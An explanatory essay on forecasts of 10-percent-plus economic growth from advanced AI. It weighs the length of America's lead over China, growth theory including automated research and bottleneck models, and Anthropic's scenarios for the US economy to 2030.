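# Economic Growth of 10 Percent or More from Advanced AI, and What a Leading Government Could Do with It

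## The claim of 10 percent growth and why the length of a lead matters

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, and its growth rate is the yearly percentage rise after inflation. Rich economies now grow at about 2 percent a year. Some people who build advanced AI expect it to raise that rate to 10 percent or more, because AI systems would do much of the work that now requires people, including scientific research. American and Chinese companies make the most capable systems, and one of the two countries may well get such an AI some time before the other. During that lead, the leading country's government would have both better technology and a faster-growing economy. How much the growth would be worth to that government depends on the growth rates and on when each country gets such an AI, and estimates of both differ widely.

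In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, addresses people who want the United States to race. Branwen grants their premise that the United States would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the work that people can do, a year before China, or two years at most, and asks, "Then what?" The achievement would prove to every other government that AGI is feasible and reveal a good deal about how to build it, so China would start a crash program, helped by imitation and theft. The leader would have millions of AGIs and perhaps a year in which to use them. In Branwen's list of options, the leader could hack the rival's AI programs, ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes, or license the technology to China to buy it off. Or it could do nothing and "enjoy 10%+ GDP growth for one year" until the Chinese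 systems come into use.

Branwen clearly sees that last option as what a government ends up with if it is unwilling to do anything harsher. Branwen compares it to the situation of the United States after 1945, when the country had the atomic bomb but no settled plan for when others would have it too. The option still deserves a proper look, because a year of fast growth might pay for something that outlasts the lead, or it might end before the money reaches anyone who could spend it.

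The lead period is the time between one country gaining a much more capable AI and its nearest rival gaining the equivalent. Growth comes from the technology's spread, or diffusion, through the leader's own economy, from laboratories into hospitals, warehouses and building sites. Diffusion to other countries ends the lead, so a government gets a growth advantage only to the extent that the technology spreads faster at home than abroad.

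### Who predicts such growth

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push economic growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) cite his figure as one of several from AI insiders and note that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double digits only in the scenario the company labels "extreme".

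Amodei's number depends on how fast AI improves and how fast the economy adopts it. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he was 90 percent confident of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He described two fast exponential curves, one for what the models can do and a later one for their diffusion through the economy. As evidence that diffusion is fast, he cited Anthropic's revenue, which he said rose about tenfold a year from 2023 to 2025. He said diffusion still takes time because a large company has to get a new tool past its lawyers and security staff and then rewrite old software around it. Patel was unpersuaded. He argued that an AI should be easier to take on than a new employee because it can read all of a firm's files in minutes, and that talk of slow diffusion may be an excuse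 for models that cannot yet do the job.

One part of an economy can also grow fast while the rest grows at an ordinary rate. At Davos, according to Ernest Chiang's notes in *Read With Me*, Amodei worried that about 10 million people, mostly in Silicon Valley, could form an economy that grows by 50 percent a year while little of that growth reaches the rest of the world. If a sector growing at 50 percent makes up one sixth of a country's GDP and everything else grows at 2 percent, GDP as a whole grows by 10 percent. So a country could reach 10 percent with most of its economy much as before, but only once the AI sector had become very large.

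Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thinks the coming decade could bring growth of 30 percent a year or more, about the level that writers on the subject call explosive growth. In his account, the growth comes from billions of automated scientists and engineers inventing technology around the clock and, once they have solved robotics, from robots building the factories that build more robots. He expects that the GDP of the leading countries would dwarf that of the countries behind "within at most a decade".

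Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised readers to allow for "economic doublings" in the 2030s in a widely shared post that Elon Musk endorsed. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100 percent a year, but the phrase could also mean slower growth. Three doublings over the decade would require about 23 percent a year, which is still more than twice the low end of Amodei's range.

These forecasts differ in mechanism as well as size. A country can produce more by adding labor and capital, or by getting more from what it already has. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output obtained from a given amount of labor and capital, and its growth is the part of GDP growth that added inputs don't explain. For example, if labor and capital both grow by 1 percent and output grows by 3 percent, TFP has grown by 2 percent. AI that does office work in place of people acts like extra labor, while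 AI that makes discoveries raises TFP. Aschenbrenner's account relies heavily on both effects, but a skeptic can accept either without the other.

### Levels and rates

It is hard to judge the size of a growth claim from the annual rate. Moll and Imas advise first asking how much richer a country will be at some future date, then working out the rate. Someone who expects it to be twice as rich in 15 years is predicting growth of 4.7 percent a year, which is well over double the present rate. A tenfold rise in 15 years requires growth of 16.6 percent a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make the country a hundred times as rich as at the start.

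The same calculation works for the predicted growth rates. Over 15 years, an economy becomes about 4 times as large if it grows 10 percent a year, about 8 times as large at 15 percent, and 51 times as large at 30 percent. If it doubles every year, it becomes 32,768 times as large. When faster growth starts later, the rate needed to reach the same size by the same date is higher. For example, an economy that grows at 2 percent for the first five years must average 6.1 percent over the next ten to double in 15 years.

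Moll and Imas think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, because double-digit growth needs several economic conditions to hold at once and they doubt that all of them will. Their exercise in levels, though, is an argument only against sustained high growth. One year at 10 percent leaves a country about 8 percent richer than one year at 2 percent would have, which is believable without a transformed world. A short burst of growth is easier to believe in than a long one because it changes the economy less, which also makes it less valuable.

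### How far ahead the United States is now

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using data through December 2025, it found that every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. In the spring of 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models.

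On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that it had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a web page. The headline overstated China's progress. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the analyst who writes as scaling01 (2026), found that Kimi K3 still trailed the US frontier by an amount that depended on the index. It was about a month and a half behind on an index weighted toward everyday coding and agent tasks, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index, which allows for how difficult each test is.

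Later scores fit that. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the American think tank SCSP, lists scores on the Epoch index of 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a five-point gap is a little over four months. This conversion is rough because the pace varies. In the first months of 2026, by Epoch AI's count, the best open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, were 8 points and four months behind the closed ones, which suggests the frontier was rising by about 24 points a year. At that pace, five points would be two and a half months.

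The newest reports suggest instead that Chinese developers may fall further behind. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported in late November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Z.ai was behind schedule with its next flagship model. It also reported that Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad. One cause is a US rule, in force since November 19, that restricts Chinese use of advanced American chips in overseas data centers. The other is that OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. A day later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said the gap could be as long as nine months.

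A lead of four to nine months seems a fair estimate for December 2026, and the gap is more likely to be widening than closing. The estimate covers only released models, and scaling01 suspected that the American companies were holding back stronger ones. If so, the true lead is longer.

Another reason to lean toward the longer figures is that published gaps are nearly always measured backward, as the time since the American frontier was where the best Chinese model is today. The lead period runs forward, from the day the leader gets a system until the day the rival has its equal. The two measures agree if both sides improve at the same steady pace, but the forward gap is longer if the leader improves faster, because the rival has to cover the distance at its own slower pace. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, about eight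 and a half to eleven months after its launch. That is about twice the backward gap in the same analysis, and the projection predates November's delays.

A single number also hides differences between fields. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested how well Kimi K3 could attack computer systems. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step break-in, while the best American models reached 28.5. On 41 tasks in writing attack code, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on about 20. A government weighing Branwen's list would care more about that gap than about web design.

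The length of a lead also depends on what the leader does. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a part that rests on domestic chips, talent and data and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They ask instead how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. The larger the American-derived part, the more of the gap would remain after a slowdown, because there would be less new American work to copy.

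### What a lead of that length is worth

Suppose two economies start at the same size. The follower grows at 2 percent a year, and the leader grows at a higher rate *g* from the first day. After *t* years, the leader's economy is ((1 + *g*) / 1.02)^*t* times as large as the follower's. The table includes a column for eight months, which is within the current range and close to the lower projections of the forward gap.

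**Size of the leader's economy as a multiple of the follower's**

| Leader's growth per year | After 8 months | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.34 |
| 10 percent | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.46 | 2.13 |
| 15 percent | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.82 | 3.32 |
| 30 percent | 1.18 | 1.27 | 3.36 | 11.3 |
| 100 percent | 1.57 | 1.96 | 29.0 | 840 |

At 10 percent annual growth, a lead of eight months makes the leader's economy 5 percent larger than its rival's. That is a lot of money, but it only slightly changes the balance between two large countries. The leader would need a little over nine years at that rate to become twice as large as the follower, just under three years at 30 percent, and about one year if its output doubled annually. To become twice as large within eight months, it would have to grow about 190 percent a year.

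The assumptions favor the leader because growth jumps to its full rate on the day the lead begins, and the follower gains nothing from the new technology until the lead ends. If the follower then also grows at 10 percent, the ratio between the two economies stays the same and the leader keeps its 5 percent advantage. A short lead would become a lasting one only if some feedback let the larger economy keep growing faster.

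The length of the lead matters more than a modest difference in the growth rate. With a one-year lead, raising growth from 10 to 15 percent increases the ratio from 1.08 to 1.13. Keeping growth at 10 percent but extending the lead to five years increases it to 1.46.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner bases his case for the importance of a short lead on military power rather than GDP. He argues that a lead of a year or two in AI far more capable than people could be decisive militarily, while the economy would take up to a decade to pull away. He thinks even a few months might be enough if AI were speeding up its own improvement so quickly that those months separated roughly human-level systems from much stronger ones. On this view, economic growth is too slow to make a six-month lead decisive, so anyone who believes in such a lead needs other reasons.

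He also argues that a country two years ahead could stop for six months in the middle of the process to check that its systems are safe without losing its lead, which a country two months ahead could not do. The rival catches up during such a pause, so time spent on safety leaves less of the lead for growth.

Branwen's option therefore works only if the growth comes, it comes within the lead, and the government can use it in time. Moll and Imas think AI's abilities are already exploding but still expect growth in single digits. Even if a country reached 10 percent, it might do so only six years after building the AI, and at current gaps its rival would by then have had the same technology for more than five years. Higher output also first appears as income to companies and households. The government has to tax or borrow its share, decide what to buy, and wait for somebody to build it, and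 a lead of eight months is shorter than one annual budget cycle.

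## Growth theory: how AI could raise growth above 10 percent, and what could prevent it

Moll and Imas doubt that double-digit growth will come soon, but they agree that standard growth theory allows it. They show that an extended version of a model economists teach to undergraduates can produce an explosion of growth from innocuous-looking numbers. The model goes back to Robert Solow's work in the 1950s. At its core is a production function, an equation that gives a country's output from its inputs:

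*Y* = *A* × *K*^*a* × *L*^(1 − *a*)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is labor, and *A* is total factor productivity. The exponent *a*, which is between 0 and 1, sets how strongly output responds to capital. Economists often use one third, as do the examples below.

If labor stays the same, doubling capital raises output by only 26 percent, and doubling output takes eight times as much capital. Each worker has more machines, but the tenth machine helps less than the second. Wear and tear grows in proportion to the capital stock. Eventually, replacing worn-out machines takes everything the country invests, and capital stops growing.

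Saving more doesn't get around this. Suppose a rich country's capital is worth three years of output, which is in the normal range, and 5 percent of it wears out each year. If its people consumed nothing and invested a whole year's output, capital would grow by 28 percent and output by about 9 percent. Growth would be lower the following year.

### Machines that replace workers

Now suppose that AI systems and robots can do everything that workers do. They count as labor in the equation, but a country gets more of them by investing, as it does with any other capital. Investment then raises both *K* and *L*, and doubling both doubles output. Once the machines far outnumber the people, human labor hardly affects the total, and output tends to be proportional to capital:

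*Y* = *A* × *K*

In this version *A* stands for the output that one unit of capital yields in a year. If a country invests a share *s* of its output and loses a share *d* of its capital to wear, or depreciation, it grows at the rate

*g* = *s* × *A* − *d*

There is no *K* on the right-hand side, so growth doesn't slow down as capital piles up.

Suppose a country has automated all work, two dollars of capital yield one dollar of output a year, so that *A* is 0.5, and 6 percent of capital wears out annually. If the country invests 40 percent of its output, it grows by 0.40 × 0.5 − 0.06, or 14 percent a year, without inventing anything. With the same automation but an investment share of 20 percent, close to the American share today, it grows by 4 percent.

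Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, gets a similar split from his own model. Annual growth is either 11.7% or 2.2%, depending on how saving responds to automation, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026). Saving might well rise, because automation moves income from workers to owners of capital, who tend to save more of it. The lower figure is close to rich countries' current growth rate.

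Depreciation matters as much as saving. If the machines wore out at 20 percent a year, a rate closer to that of computer chips than of buildings, the country investing 40 percent of its output would not grow at all. Chips also improve, so each replacement does more work for the same money, which would offset some of the loss.

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Philip Trammell and Korinek review research on AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, and they call this result robust. Full automation would also lower the labor share, the fraction of national income paid to workers, because the machines' earnings would go to their owners. Growth also rises in the arithmetic above, but whether it passes 10 percent depends on *s*, *A* and *d*.

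The equation also describes an economy in which machines already do nearly all the work, and reaching that point takes time. Suppose AI workers begin as 5 percent of all labor and double in number every year, while everything else stays fixed. Output then grows by 3.3 percent in the first year, 6.3 percent in the second and 11.3 percent in the third. A lead of four to nine months would end during the first year, well before growth reached 10 percent.

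### Automated research

Better technology raises *A*, and AI could speed that up by doing research. Economists describe research with an equation for new ideas:

*dA*/*dt* = *R*^λ × *A*^φ

The left-hand side is the amount of technology added per unit of time, and *R* is the amount of research work. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so twice as many researchers produce less than twice as many discoveries. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects the next discovery. Economists usually put it below 1 because good ideas get harder to find.

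With φ below 1 and a fixed number of researchers, technology keeps improving but by a smaller percentage each year. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate *n*, technology's growth rate settles at λ*n*/(1 − φ). For example, if λ is 1, φ is −1 and the number of researchers grows 4 percent a year, technology improves by 2 percent a year. On this account, rich countries have kept growing because they kept adding researchers.

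AI can change the outcome because better technology then yields more researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the version that most recent models use. Let *C* be a fixed stock of computing power and let *A* now measure how efficiently AI runs on it, so that the amount of AI research work is *C* × *A*. Putting that in place of *R* gives

*dA*/*dt* = *C*^λ × *A*^(λ + φ)

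If λ + φ is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate of *A*. At exactly 1 the growth rate is constant, and below 1 it falls. With λ at 0.75, each doubling of *A* raises its growth rate by 19 percent if φ is 0.5, but lowers it by 16 percent if φ is 0. Nobody knows these exponents well enough to be sure whether their sum is above or below 1.

When the sum is above 1, *A* reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field literally expects this; researchers who use such models expect them to stop matching reality somewhat earlier. He also argues that a singularity is harder to get than the equation suggests, because in each round AI researchers need time to find an improvement and somebody needs time to build the next system with it. Unless the time per round shrinks toward zero, capabilities can grow extremely fast but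 can't become infinite at a finite date. If one round takes three months, an eight-month lead allows two complete rounds, whatever the exponents are.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes several things that people call an "intelligence explosion." A feedback loop exists whenever today's output helps produce tomorrow's, and AI has had such loops for a long time. Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition, in which AI progress speeds up without additional people or computing power from outside. The paper reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. An AI company's report that its models make its researchers faster is evidence of a feedback loop, but the stronger claims need more evidence.

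Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tested for self-sustaining acceleration with data on recent AI progress. The test holds computing power and the number of human researchers fixed, and requires each round of research both to sufficiently reduce the computing power AI workers need and to enlarge the share of research tasks they can do. Neither improvement can make up for the lack of the other. More efficient AI workers are of limited use if people still have to do essential parts of the research, and if AI can do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the same computing power has to cover more work.

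Each condition holds if doubling cumulative research effort yields more than one doubling, of the range of tasks in one case and of efficiency in the other. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 doublings for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulated draws. An explosion occurred in 85 percent of the draws with the fastest fifth of efficiency progress and in none of those with the slowest fifth. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

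So the odds look about even, but only for a simplified case. Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that laboratories need for experiments and training, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says that limited data and computing power for experiments may slow software progress. If so, his estimate is too high. But computing power does grow in reality, so AI progress could speed up even if the loop failed his test.

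Faster progress in AI doesn't automatically make the rest of the economy more productive. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up the transformation caused by automating production, but might not cause it alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedbacks that connect research and production. Discoveries in one field help research in others, as when better software helps engineers design better chips, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if together these feedbacks outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

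*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plainer summary by the same four economists, says that automating 8 percent of tasks would double growth and automating 13 percent would make it explosive. These strikingly low thresholds show how strong the feedbacks are when they reinforce one another. Because the thresholds are only five percentage points apart, the outcome depends heavily on estimating the strength of those feedbacks correctly.

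The earlier formula *sA* − *d* shows what research adds to automated production. A country that invests 20 percent of its output and loses 6 percent of its capital a year grows at 4 percent when *A* is 0.5, and it needs an *A* of 0.8 to grow at 10 percent. Raising *A* from 0.5 to 0.8 takes 24 years if *A* improves by 2 percent a year, but only five if automated research raises that pace to 10 percent.

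### Bottlenecks

In the cases so far, machines could do all the work of making goods. If they can do only part of it, the rest may become a bottleneck, a necessary task or input that limits total output because AI doesn't speed it up. The economist William Baumol described the effect in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to play as it did two centuries ago, while factories have become much more productive. Live music has therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

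*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies Baumol's insight to AI. It shows that under some conditions, an economy that has automated nearly everything still grows at a steady rate, and owners of capital receive well under 100 percent of income. Similarly, the parts of research that remain slow can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates the rest, because discoveries depend on those parts too.

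How much a bottleneck limits growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can replace another. If this elasticity is below 1, people buy more of something when it gets cheaper, but its share of their spending still falls. Most spending then goes to the tasks that have not become cheaper.

Take an economy with two equally important kinds of task and an elasticity of 0.5. If *X* and *Z* are the amounts of each, output is

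*Y* = 2 / (1/*X* + 1/*Z*)

Both amounts start at 1, so output starts at 1. AI then makes the *X* tasks almost free. If everyone stays in their old job, *X* becomes enormous, 1/*X* goes to zero and output rises to 2. If the people who did the *X* tasks move to the *Z* tasks, *Z* doubles and output rises to 4. Further improvement in the *X* tasks can't raise output above 4. The table shows the intermediate stages, after workers have moved.

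**Effect of making half of all tasks more productive, with an elasticity of 0.5**

| Productivity gain in the automated half | Total output (start = 1) | Share of spending on the automated half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 50 percent |
| 10 times | 2.3 | 24 percent |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 9 percent |
| 10,000 times | 3.9 | 1 percent |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | 0 percent |

The first tenfold improvement more than doubles output. Going from a hundredfold to a ten-thousandfold improvement raises output by less than a fifth, because by then people spend so little on the automated half that making it cheaper hardly helps them.

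The limit applies to the level of output, so an economy can still grow fast while approaching it. A fourfold rise takes 15 years at 9.7 percent a year, or ten years at 14.9 percent. A country could therefore have a decade of double-digit growth while people still did half of its tasks, if the other half became almost free within that decade. Growth would then fall back unless AI took over more tasks.

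Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links. Every task in their model is essential, so even if all tasks but one were unlimited, the remaining task would cap output. They also use the model to explain past growth. They estimate that since 1950, machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs, and that most growth came from shifting tasks from people to machines. If the United States had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving its existing machines, 87 percent of private-business TFP growth through 2023 would not have happened.

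That history gives the weak-links view more support than theory alone would. But the 87 percent figure is less reliable than it looks, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated in which year. They themselves call this a "heroic measurement".

Their finding also implies that if growth comes from handing new tasks to machines, faster automation should mean faster growth. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling on output is 1 divided by the square of the share of tasks that people must still do. The ceiling is 4 when that share is one half, 100 when it is one tenth, and 10,000 when it is one hundredth. If the share shrinks by 5 percent a year, from 50 percent to 47.5 percent and so on, the ceiling rises by almost 11 percent a year. In Davidson and colleagues' model, too, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances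 fast enough.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) makes a more general version of this argument. It divides work into bottleneck tasks, which are essential for growth, and supplementary tasks, which are not. With AGI, computing power can do all valuable work, so the economy eventually automates every bottleneck as computing power expands. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but this doesn't limit growth. That conclusion follows from the definition of AGI, and the skeptic's remaining objection is about timing. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects growth to accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

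### Five assumptions and the replies to them

Moll and Imas group the conditions for double-digit growth, which they doubt will all hold, into five assumptions.

One objection is that AI would have to automate work quickly and throughout the economy to raise growth this much. An economy made up largely of offices, hospitals and building sites could take a long time to reorganize around even a very capable system. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reply with results from GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, in which automating 30 percent of tasks can push growth above 20 percent. This is a good answer on breadth but a weaker one on speed, because with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, making 30 percent of tasks free would only double output, and at 20 percent growth a year output doubles in less than four years. Sustaining that rate for longer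 would take more capital, better technology or further automation.

Fast growth also requires people to keep spending heavily on the things AI makes cheap. They might instead spend more on things that stay expensive because the work is too messy to automate, because production needs scarce land or minerals, or because customers are paying partly for a human being's involvement. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls this last group the relational sector and expects it to absorb workers as factories and offices once absorbed farm workers. The more of their income people spend in this sector, the less automation elsewhere adds to GDP.

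Restrepo's distinction is one reply, since a concert with human musicians can be valuable without slowing down a chip factory. Another is that rich societies have always invented new things to buy, so extra income need not go to human performers and craftspeople. On physical limits, Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* discusses an estimate from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others. According to the estimate, the industrial economy could double about once a year if labor were free, with scarce raw materials treated as a constraint but not a hard limit. But free labor is a very large assumption, and how fast people and machines can actually build has to be measured.

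This assumption may matter less to a government than to an economist. If households spent most of their money on human teachers, cooks and musicians, measured GDP growth could be modest even as factories multiplied. A government that wanted ships or power stations would care mainly about the factories.

Growth could also stall if too few people can buy the output. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* cites the writer Martin Ford, who argued that a mass-market economy must decline once automation removes most jobs, because workers are also the customers. The usual answer is that the income still goes to somebody. Owners of capital can spend it or invest it, and investing also means buying output. In the 14 percent example above, investors buy 40 percent of everything the country makes. This answer holds only as long as investors expect the new capital to be profitable.

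Firms seem to be investing as if they expect AI to raise growth substantially. In a 2026 working paper, Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter estimate future growth from firms' spending on AI. In their scenarios, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points of cumulative GDP growth by 2030, and expected long-run growth is about 7 percent a year. Investment is therefore probably not the weakest of the five assumptions, at least for now. But 7 percent is still below the 10 percent threshold, and the estimate rests on firms' expectations, which may be wrong.

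AI-driven cyberattacks could also destroy much of what AI adds. Jones thinks weak links make this more dangerous, because breaking one link, for example by hacking the financial system, can badly damage an economy that depends on all of them. AI can also help defenders find and repair flaws, but a stronger reason to doubt that attacks would keep growth below 10 percent is that they would have to destroy a rising share of output every year. Attacks would have to destroy nearly 2 percent of output in the first year to bring growth down from 12 percent to below 10, and if they then destroyed the same share each year, growth would return to 12 percent. A single catastrophic attack could still do enormous damage. So could fear of attacks if it kept banks and hospitals from using AI, though in that case the assumption that failed would be the first one, fast adoption.

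Moll and Imas's final condition is explosive technological growth from automated research. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives odds that each of three feedback loops could keep progress accelerating on its own: about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. These odds are judgments, though the 50 percent happens to match Tadepalli's result. The chip production loop is the most likely but also the slowest, because it requires building factories. The software loop has the lowest odds, but it can run on existing computers, so it is the one that could matter for a country whose lead lasts less than a year.

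This last assumption isn't necessary, either. The country that automated all work and invested 40 percent of its output grew at 14 percent with no technological progress. It needed much more automation and saving to make up for that, so the assumptions can partly substitute for one another, which weakens the case that all of them must hold. They are also far from independent. AI good enough to run a laboratory would probably also be good at much office and warehouse work, and rapid automation would give firms a reason to invest. So if each of the five assumptions had a 70 percent chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would probably be higher than the 17 percent it would be if they were independent.

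Moll and Imas have a stronger case about timing. Their claim concerns the next 10 to 15 years, and most of the replies show that growth could pass 10 percent under conditions nobody has yet observed. The doubt about adoption seems the most serious, because slow adoption would hold back every mechanism at once.

### Conditions without dates

Theory can show that growth of 10 percent is possible and what it requires, but the date depends on numbers that economists have to measure or guess. Jones and Tonetti get very different forecasts from the same equations. If AI continues the pattern of American private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. In both cases automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, but growth explodes only when machines take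 over the last tasks that limit output.

*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, notes that growth in his fastest scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040. The reply forecasts at least 30 percent by then, mainly because it projects earlier automation. In both accounts, growth takes off once machines can do nearly everything, so they disagree less than their forecasts suggest. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the divide between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links.

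Economists can't settle that with better equations, because they lack some of the most important numbers. In the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), Imas says that economists have no data on consumer demand elasticities, meaning how much more of each thing people buy as its price falls or their income rises. He adds that O*NET, the American database of occupations and their tasks, is of very low quality and rarely updated. Small errors in such numbers have large effects. If AI makes half of all tasks free, output can rise at most fourfold when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, but 32-fold when it is 0.8.

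## Simulations with numbers: what must be assumed to reach 10 percent

A simulation needs a value for every one of those numbers, so economists assume values for the ones nobody has measured and then calculate growth year by year. The results are no more reliable than the assumptions, but they show how much work AI would have to take over, and how soon, for an economy to grow by 10 percent a year.

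*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed simulation of the next few years, and covers the US economy to the start of 2030. It comes from Anthropic, which sells AI and so has an interest in high growth estimates. Jones also developed the weak-links argument. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, probably the best-known skeptic about AI and growth, commented on a draft, although Anthropic didn't ask its reviewers to endorse the conclusions.

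### From tasks to GDP

In the simulation, work consists of tasks, and each task consists of the many occasions on which somebody does it. For example, reviewing contracts is a task, and AI may review some contracts while lawyers review the rest. AI can affect only office, professional, managerial and sales occupations, which employ 62 percent of American workers. It does not change the work of others, such as construction workers and electricians.

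Productivity then depends on how much of the country's work AI is able to do, how often people use it for that work, and how much it saves each time. Workers receive about 60 percent of national income, so the approximate rise in total factor productivity is

TFP gain = 0.6 × share of work AI can do × share of that work for which people use it × cost saving

The cost saving is measured on a logarithmic scale, where 0.30 means that costs fall by 26 percent, 0.45 means 36 percent and 0.80 means 55 percent. If AI can do 30 percent of all work, people use it for 40 percent of that work, and the cost saving where they use it is 0.45, TFP rises by 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent.

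The formula doesn't distinguish between AI replacing a worker and assisting one, because the saving is the same either way. But the difference matters for GDP. A lawyer who is assisted by AI still reviews contracts. When AI takes over the reviews, computers do them and the lawyer can eventually produce something else, so the economy uses more capital with the same number of people. In the most extreme scenario, the country has 56 percent more capital in 2030 than it would have had without AI, and this adds more to GDP than the 13 percent rise in TFP does.

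The elasticity of substitution between tasks is set to 0.5, the value that made bottlenecks so restrictive in the previous section's examples. At 0.5, half of each gain from assisting workers goes into doing more of the same task, and the other half frees labor for other work. The evidence for this number is thin. The number comes from one study of three broad occupation groups, and other estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

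### Three scenarios for 2030

All three of the paper's scenarios start from its estimate that, in mid-2026, AI could do 14 percent of the country's work and people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. The scenarios diverge mostly after 2027.

**Anthropic's scenarios for the start of 2030**

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work AI can do | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
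| Share of that work for which people use it | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| Fall in cost when people use it | 26 percent | 36 percent | 55 percent |
| AI use that replaces workers instead of assisting them | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
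| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |

Growth passes 10 percent only in the extreme scenario, which differs from the modest one in three inputs. AI can do 2.5 times as much work, people use it three times as often for that work, and the saving is 2.7 times as large on the logarithmic scale. Multiplied together, these differences make the productivity gain 20 times as large.

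The growth rate depends more on how fast AI takes over work than on how much it has already taken over. On the extreme path, the share of all work done with AI rises from 17 to 30 percent during 2029 alone. On the substantial path, it rises from 7 to 12 percent. With inputs halfway between the two, the paper's approximate formulas give growth of roughly 10 percent in 2029. In that case, AI could do 40 percent of the country's work, people would use it for half of that, costs would fall by 46 percent wherever they used it, and the share of all work done with AI would rise from 11 to 20 percent within the year. In this model, 10 percent growth requires changes of about that size and lasts only as long as AI keeps taking over work at that pace.

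In a survey, a sample of American adults predicted what AI would be able to do by 2030 and how much people would use it. When the model is run on the predictions of the 3,259 people who answered every question, the median answers imply growth of 5.3 percent, but a quarter of the respondents gave answers that imply 10 percent or more.

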